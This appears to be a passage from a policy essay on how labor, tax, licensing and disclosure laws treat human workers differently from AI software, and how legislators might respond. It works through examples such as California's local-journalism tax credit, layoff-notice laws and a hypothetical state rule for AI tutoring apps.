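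*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) uses a different model to compare competing AI suppliers with a monopolist who keeps the price high. As most people would expect, the monopolist's price slows adoption and displaces fewer workers, though the economy also produces less. In the model, everyone who wants a job has one, so AI harms the workers it competes with by pushing them into other tasks at lower pay. The higher the price of AI, the less their wages fall.

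The two models disagree mainly because one fixes wages and the other fixes employment, while in real labor markets both can change. The fixed-wage model is closer for a job at the legal minimum, where pay can't fall and the worker is likely to lose hours or the job. Jackson and Kanik's fixed-employment model is a better guide for a freelance translator, whose pay can fall freely. The job data do support one result of the fixed-wage simulation, that firms can displace people for years without dismissing many.

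### Layoff counts and notice laws

Official and industry records of AI layoffs are a poor guide for the same reason. US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 through November, 21% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. In November, technology companies, consumer-goods makers and insurers all cited AI.

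This count relies on employers' announcements and the reasons they chose to give. A company that overhired, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Another may avoid mentioning AI to prevent bad publicity. US employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the AI total is less than 1% of all layoffs over the same period. The total also omits the jobs that Raymond and Dillon found missing, because employers don't announce the graduates they didn't hire.

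Larger US employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. In 2025, New York's labor department added a question to its notice form about whether AI was a cause, and no employer said yes in the first year. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

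New York's experience suggests that a form asking employers why they are cutting jobs will show little about automation. Employers usually replace workers with software gradually. A company might buy software in spring, leave vacancies open through the summer and close a half-empty office in the autumn, and its manager could honestly give "restructuring" as the reason.

Other states are still trying to track job losses caused by AI. California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027, requires employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state's Employment Development Department must publish a quarterly summary of job losses caused by technology and study AI's effects on hiring. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since October 2026, adds AI and other technological change to layoff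 notices and requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

The study of hiring is the most promising part of the California act, since the effect seems to be in hiring. The notices will have the same weakness as New York's unless the state defines "responsible" and checks some of the answers. A bill in Congress from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. The bill would also depend on employers' own accounts.

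Better records would still not show whether the law was a cause of the replacement. A firm can report that it replaced ten clerks with software, but it can hardly know whether it would have done so if payroll taxes had been two percentage points lower.

### A study that could settle it

California's fast-food rule offers a better test. Several chains already use AI to take drive-through orders, which is close to what a cashier does on a headset. A large chain must pay at least $20 an hour, while a chain with fewer than 60 restaurants can pay the state's general minimum, $16.90 in 2026. Both face the same customers, rents and taxes, and can buy the same software.

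Large chains adopt new technology sooner everywhere, so a researcher would also need large and small chains in neighboring states. Suppose that this is the share of restaurants where AI takes the orders (the figures are invented):

| | Chains with 60 or more restaurants | Smaller chains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Neighboring states | 22% | 16% | 6 points |

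Size alone accounts for six points, based on the neighboring states, and the other six would be the effect of the wage rule. This comparison assumes that small chains in California did not raise pay to match the large ones. Dube found that such spillovers were limited.

Restaurants also choose when to buy AI, and an owner who expects to shrink may buy sooner. To address this, a researcher could follow Raymond and Dillon's approach and compare restaurants whose ordering-system contracts happened to expire this year with restaurants whose contracts had years to run. If the wage rule speeds adoption, an expiring contract should lead to AI more often at the chains the rule covers than at other chains.

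To find out whether AI also replaced workers, the researcher would need payroll data on hours, new hires and departures, and a count of restaurants that opened or closed. If AI spread faster at the covered chains but total hours didn't fall, the rule would have sped up automation without replacing workers overall, as the write-offs seem to have done in factories. The researcher could also compare hours spent cooking with hours spent taking orders. The ordering software doesn't cook, so if both fell equally fast, the cause would probably be something other than AI.

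To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a six-point effect, the study would need about 1,450 restaurants in each of the four groups, and more if restaurants in the same chain tend to act alike. Detecting a one-point effect would take about 52,000 in each group. The contributions that US law requires for an office employee are only about 7% of the total cost, and the differences between states are smaller still. A study of payroll taxes built this way would probably find nothing even if the taxes had a small effect.

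For payroll taxes, a government could create the difference itself. It could hold a lottery among firms that employ people in jobs where AI costs nearly as much as a person, and pay the winners' required contributions for two years. At $2.56 an hour, that would cost about $5,100 a year for each full-time office employee, or roughly $100 million a year for 1,000 firms with 20 such employees each. If the winners bought as much AI and hired as few people as the losers, payroll taxes would not be driving replacement in those jobs. The choice of jobs matters because in ordinary customer service, where software is already far cheaper than a person, the lottery would almost certainly show no effect.

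Studying likeness law might answer the question sooner, because the legal difference there can be the whole fee. A researcher could count the AI-made models in online catalogs from before and after June 2025, when New York's consent rule for models' replicas took effect. The study would compare retailers that hire mostly through New York agencies with retailers that hire in states without such a rule. Retailers don't always disclose which models are real, so the count would depend on their cooperation or on New York's labeling law, which took effect a year later.

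## How to choose a remedy

Legislators will have to act, or decide not to, before anyone runs those studies. Much of their decision doesn't depend on the results, because patients need protection from bad medical advice no matter how many doctors keep their jobs.

Governments have six ways to respond to a gap, and they have tried or proposed all of them:

| Response | Example | How it can go wrong |
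|---|---|---|
| Extend the duty to AI | California sends traffic notices to the makers of driverless cars | Achieves nothing if the duty protected the worker |
| Require disclosure | New York's label for synthetic performers | Helps only people who would choose differently once they know |
| Reserve the task for a person | California's human-only teaching posts | The person may hold the post and do little of the work |
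| Lighten the duty on people | Pilot programs with looser driving hours | Can bring back the danger that the duty prevented |
| Change prices | Robot taxes, or California's tax credit for local reporters | Pays for jobs that would exist anyway, or is too small to matter |
| Leave the gap alone | No hours limits for a truck with no driver | The gap may grow as AI improves |

### Start with whom the duty protects

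If a duty protects customers, or bystanders such as other drivers, they still need that protection when software does the work, so the legislature should write the duty to cover whoever performs the task. "No person may practice therapy without a license" leaves room to argue about whether chatbots are covered. The law would be much clearer if it required anyone who offers to treat a mental illness, through staff or software, to keep what clients say confidential and respond to suicide threats.

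Rewriting a duty this way takes some work because many duties describe the worker instead of the result. Software can't earn a master's degree or complete 3,000 supervised hours, so copying those requirements into a rule for software would ban it. A legislature that wants a ban should pass one openly. Otherwise, it has to identify what the degree was supposed to guarantee, such as noticing that a client is in danger, and require that instead. This works only where a regulator can measure the result. A regulator can send a chatbot a thousand test messages to see how it responds to suicide threats, but there is no equally good test of whether six months of therapy helped.

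If the duty protects the worker, extending it to software makes no sense. A minimum wage for software would have to be paid to somebody, and it would in effect be a tax no matter who received it. The actors' union already has such a payment in its commercials contract. The realistic remedies are prices and employment rules that apply when an employer replaces someone, such as severance, notice or a duty to bargain. Merchant reports that in 2026 Newsom vetoed a modest California bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. Such notice gives current staff time to negotiate but does nothing for the people an employer would have hired later.

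If the duty protects a depicted person, the legislature should extend it to AI substitutes only where someone is still harmed. An altered picture of a real woman harms her even if software made most of it, so her consent should still matter. An invented face belongs to nobody. Viewers may feel deceived by it, but that is a consumer protection problem that a label can address. Consent rules protected models' jobs only by accident, so it would be better to help models who lose work through pay or employment rules than to widen likeness rights until they cover every invented face.

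Some duties protect several groups and need to be split by group. For example, limits on driving hours can lapse for a truck with no driver but still make sense for the remote staff who monitor it.

Some gaps are also too small to be worth closing, such as the one created by required contributions in the customer-service example. A legislature worried about those employees would do better to spend the money on retraining them or supporting them while they look for work.

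### Testing legal neutrality

Legal neutrality instead depends on whether the law treats a person and an AI system differently when they do the same thing. Abbott presents it as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons. For example, a person may be more efficient than a machine at mining in hazardous conditions, but automation could still be preferable because it is safer. Abbott thinks that because AI lacks humanlike interests, treating it like a person is justified only when that benefits people.

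Abbott would rather abolish payroll taxes than add new taxes on AI, because AI taxes would be complicated and could penalize businesses that really do produce more with fewer people. Payroll taxes bring in about 35% of federal revenue, so Congress would have to replace the money, for example with higher corporate, capital gains, property or sales taxes. In accident law, Abbott would judge AI by the negligence standard that applies to people. Once AI is much safer than people, courts would hold people to the AI standard, so a driver could be liable for a crash that an AI would have avoided but no human could. Treating AI and people alike would then make human driving more expensive than it is now.

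The principle is hardest to apply when people disagree about what counts as the same task. Software that summarizes transcripts of school board meetings does the same work as a reporter if the task is to publish 400 words about each meeting, but not if the task is to find out why the superintendent resigned. Publishers and unions will each pick the definition that suits them. One workable test is to ask which features customers would complain about if they were missing. A therapy client would complain if a court could read the conversations, so a chatbot without that protection offers a different service from a therapist, even if the conversations read the same.

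Neutrality also raises the question of whether people deserve preference, since losing work can leave a person without a home but doesn't harm software. Abbott would let the more efficient option win and use the tax revenue to help displaced workers through retraining or even a basic income. That is a good answer if governments fund the help, but a legislature that adopts neutral rules this year can't commit a later one to doing so. Money may also not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep their political influence partly because the economy needs them, and a basic income wouldn't replace that source of influence. This argument is speculative, but if it is right, it justifies some preference for people even when software is more efficient.

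Neutrality would also remove barriers that protect jobs. Applied consistently, it is as much an argument against California's former ban on heavy driverless trucks as against payroll taxes, and Abbott would let AI count as an inventor too. Where AI is already far cheaper than people, full neutrality would probably hurt workers more than it helped them. Abolishing every tax on the office employee described earlier would save hardly any such jobs, because the software would still be far cheaper. The truck ban, while it lasted, kept a driver in every heavy truck in the state. If unions argue for neutrality in the tax code, employers will probably use the same argument against licensing laws.

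The neutrality principle is most useful for finding differences in the law that nobody intended. If no one can explain why a person and a program face different duties, the difference is probably an accident, and a legislature can fix it without deciding whether it accepts the principle.

### Equal duties with unequal costs

A duty worded identically for people and software can still widen the gap, because software may comply more cheaply. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, including filing reports, tracking changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. They agree on this although they say they disagree about how much to regulate AI. They cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks.

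Their reasoning about companies that must follow AI rules also applies when a person competes with a program. Suppose a state requires a written record of every therapy session, whether a person or a chatbot conducts it. If a therapist's time is worth $150 an hour and each record takes her ten minutes, each one costs her $25. A chatbot can produce its record for less than a cent. If the therapist lets software draft the record and spends two minutes checking it, her cost falls to $5. Allowing people to use the same tools therefore closes most of the gap without the loss of protection that would come from exempting them from the duty.

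Automation doesn't reduce every compliance cost. O'Keefe and Frazier point to tasks that by their nature need human input, and to rules that impose a fixed delay, such as a six-month wait before a developer may release its most advanced model for anyone to download. A legislature could impose requirements like these on AI to even out compliance costs between AI and people. Customers would then wait longer, and the government would collect no revenue, as it would from a tax. A human sign-off is worth requiring only where the reviewer is likely to catch a problem.

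O'Keefe and Frazier also propose *automatability triggers*, under which a rule takes effect only once AI can handle most of the compliance. Their example is a bill to control the export of AI models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated test exists that wrongly flags no more than 1% of models, misses no more than 1%, and costs at most $10,000 per model. This would spare small firms the expense of hiring biologists to test their models. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger could bring the rule in too late if the danger arrives before such a test exists.

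A trigger would also put people at a disadvantage in fields where they already bear the duty. Therapists, for example, would go on keeping records while chatbot companies waited for the cheap tool to arrive. It would be fairer to apply the basic duty to everyone at once and use the trigger only for more expensive requirements, such as detailed audits.

A related proposal is to presume that a firm obeyed the law if it properly used an approved compliance system, unless someone shows otherwise. Regulators should also make this presumption available to therapists who work alone, or it will become one more advantage for software companies.

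### Paying newsrooms to keep reporters

California's new tax credit for employing local journalists is a good test of a price remedy because it pays directly for human workers. *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the credit on September 30, 2026, for tax years beginning from 2027 through 2031. An outlet gets $15,000 for each new full-time position and $7,500 for each part-time journalist, on top of the credit for existing reporters. An outlet that owes less tax than its credit gets the difference in cash.

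According to the Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis*, to qualify as full-time, a journalist must live in California, work at least 30 hours a week and earn at least $35,000 a year. The Board counts about 2,600 journalists at about 600 outlets and expects the credit to cost $40 million in 2027. The same act limits how much executive pay large companies can deduct, which should raise $57 million that year.

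An outlet that replaces reporters with software loses the credit. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a group that pushed for the credit, told Merchant that it "literally changes the math of automation", but it would change a publisher's decision only where software costs nearly as much as the reporter. If she costs $70,000 a year and the software $10,000, the publisher still saves $40,000 after losing a $20,000 credit. The credit is more likely to save her job by keeping a struggling newspaper open. That may have been the point, since the stated goal of an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, was financial relief for struggling local outlets.

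The credit also allows automation inside the newsroom. The act counts editors and digital producers as journalists, so a publisher could move five reporters from reporting to checking AI-written stories and still collect $100,000.

The California Department of Finance's *Bill Analysis* (2026) opposed the bill while it was pending, saying it would mainly subsidize jobs that already exist. An outlet with six journalists would get the credit, as would one that had just laid off two of its six. The Department also objected that the bill did not cap the total cost.

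A rough calculation supports the first objection. The United States has lost about 75% of its local journalists since 2002, or about 6% a year, according to Rebuild Local News' *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois*. If California's 2,600 journalists would also decline by 6% a year without the credit, and the credit stopped the decline completely, it would preserve about 2,100 years of work by 2031. *California invests in local news* (Peck, 2026) puts the projected cost at more than $200 million over five years, or about $95,000 for each year of work preserved. If the credit stopped only half the decline, the figure would be about $190,000. In the first year, roughly 2,450 of the 2,600 jobs would have survived without the credit. Supporters can fairly reply that local reporting benefits many people who never pay for it, but the state would still pay a lot for each job it saves.

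Illinois has tried this since 2025. It offers $15,000 for each existing journalist and $10,000 for each new position, and it caps the total. In the first year, outlets claimed all of the $4 million set aside for existing jobs but only 26% of the $1 million for new ones. In 2026, more than two-thirds of the hiring money was again unclaimed by July, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State* (2026). Rebuild Local News, which helped design the program, found that some publishers, including one who said their neighborhood paper was "hanging on by a thread," doubted they could keep paying a new reporter after the one-time subsidy ended.

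California's hiring bonus is larger, and the new reporter also qualifies for the ordinary credit from the second year, so more employers may use the bonus. But the state may never learn how many jobs the credit saved, because the act requires the Franchise Tax Board to report how many taxpayers claim the credit and how much they receive, but not how many journalists they employed before and after.

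### What courts, Congress and other states allow

Labels are the remedy most exposed to free-speech challenges, because they make a company say something. In 1985, in a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the US Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the burden isn't excessive. In 2018 it blocked a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centers put a notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages in some places. A short "AI-generated" label on a coffee commercial looks much more like the disclosures the Court allowed in 1985. A required warning that AI tutors harm learning would be harder to defend, because people dispute that claim. A label on a film or a political satire would also be harder to defend than one on an advertisement, because courts protect commercial speech less.

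Federal officials are also trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws.

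Butler is probably right about the executive order, but federal pressure can work without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still undecided.

Congress could override state laws, though its more recent proposals would leave states more power. A House draft in June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The later FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of November 19 would also let stronger state laws stand. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies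 that use AI, protections for minors and states' own purchasing rules.

Those exceptions are a reason to write the duty around the task. If a state requires every tutoring service to respond to signs of abuse, the rule applies generally, to whoever offers the service. A rule that singles out AI developers is far more open to legal challenge. The distinction may be unclear when one company both builds the software and sells the service, because a court could treat that company as a developer.

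States also have to compete with each other. A duty that depends on where the customer lives reaches sellers everywhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of the farms are in other states. Businesses can escape a duty much more easily if it depends on where the employee works. If one state raises the cost of employing tutors, its agencies lose business to tutors in the next state and to software running anywhere. Companies can also avoid a state tax on automated work by running the software elsewhere. Abbott thinks people exaggerate the danger that higher taxes will drive investment out of a market as large as the United States, but a single state has less room to raise them.

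### A state that wants rules for AI tutoring

Suppose tutoring agencies complain to a legislature that AI apps don't have to follow the rules agencies do, and parents complain that nobody checks the apps. An agency charges $45 an hour, or $180 a month for four one-hour sessions, while an app costs $20 a month. The state requires human tutors to pass a criminal-record check, report suspected abuse and write parents a note after each session, and its ordinary wage and payroll laws apply. These figures and rules are invented, and many real states require less of private tutors.

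The record check protects children from dangerous adults. Software can't be alone with a child after a lesson, but the company's staff may read what pupils type or join a chat when the software gets stuck. The state should require a check for anyone who can contact a pupil privately through a tutoring service or read messages labeled with the pupil's name. The software could also produce something sexual or dangerous, which a record check isn't meant to prevent. The state should separately require companies to test for such replies and correct them. This duty would apply only to software because the danger comes only from software.

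Reporting abuse is the most important duty to extend, because a child may tell any tutor, human or not, about being hit at home. An app can scan every message, but somebody has to read what it flags. Suppose 50,000 pupils each have two sessions a week for 36 weeks, or 3.6 million sessions in all, and 100 of those sessions contain a real disclosure. If the app wrongly flags one session in 1,000, a trained reviewer has 3,600 false alarms to read. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, that costs $24,000, or 48 cents a pupil. If it wrongly flags one in 100, reading the 36,000 false alarms costs $240,000. The company could afford even that, but the reviewer would probably start to skim after reading 360 false alarms for every real disclosure. The 1% error rate in O'Keefe and Frazier's example would be far too high for this job. The app will also miss things that a tutor in the room could see, such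 as a bruise.

The note to parents takes five minutes of a tutor's time, which costs the agency about $2.50 a session. It costs the app almost nothing. The state could keep requiring the note from both but let human tutors check and send one drafted by software. That would save the agency up to $10 a month per pupil.

Wage and payroll laws protect the tutor, so there is nothing to extend to the app. If the required contributions come to $2.50 an hour, abolishing them would save another $10 a month. With both savings, the agency would still charge $160, eight times as much as the app. A credit that brought the fee down to the app's price would cost the state $160 per pupil per month, or $14.4 million for 10,000 pupils over a nine-month school year. For $1.62 million, the state could instead pay the agency's full fee for the 1,000 pupils who are furthest behind. If legislators believe that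 some children need a human tutor, paying for those pupils would help far more per dollar than subsidizing everyone.

Banning AI tutors would leave families who can afford $20 a month, but not $180, without a tutor. Reserving work for people makes more sense in public schools, provided the law sets how much work the person must do as well as their job title. Requiring a teacher to spend 15 minutes a week with each of 30 pupils who use an AI tutor would take seven and a half hours a week. The legislature should decide whether to pay for those hours before it requires them.

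The bill's hardest part is defining a tutoring service. If the definition depends on marketing, companies will drop the word "tutor", as some wellness apps avoid the word "therapy". The state could cover any service that a company offers to children for schoolwork, or that it knows children regularly use that way. That would include many general chatbots, where a child's disclosure of abuse matters just as much. But to know which users are children, a company may have to check everyone's age and collect more personal data. A cautious state might begin with services that schools buy or that offer accounts for children, and extend the law if pupils switch to other services.

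The app should also tell pupils and parents whether a person is reading the conversation. This notice is short and factual, so it should survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a rule about what the software may teach. The rest of the bill protects minors, and most of it applies to any tutoring service, so the FRONTIER Act's exceptions would probably preserve it. The bill applies wherever the company is based. The state would not license the software, since it doesn't license human tutors. Before the law takes effect, the state should record how many tutors work there, what they charge, how many pupils use each kind of service, and how many abuse reports come from tutoring.

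### Signs that a remedy has failed

Two years later, the state could compare those records with new ones and look for these signs:

- Companies have renamed their products, and a "study companion" now does what the tutoring app did without following the rules.
- Pupils have moved from covered services to general chatbots that the law doesn't reach.
- Reviewers clear flagged messages faster than anyone could read them, or agree with the software almost every time.
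- Agencies are closing faster than before the law, which may mean that rules written for everyone cost human tutors more than they cost the apps.
- A subsidy goes almost entirely to people who already had jobs, while the money for new hires sits unspent, as in Illinois.
- Parents see the disclosure and choose exactly as they did before. The label may still be worth keeping as a matter of honesty, but it isn't protecting anyone's job.
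- The state has fined nobody. Every company may be complying, or nobody may be checking, and an inspector posing as a pupil could find out which in an afternoon.
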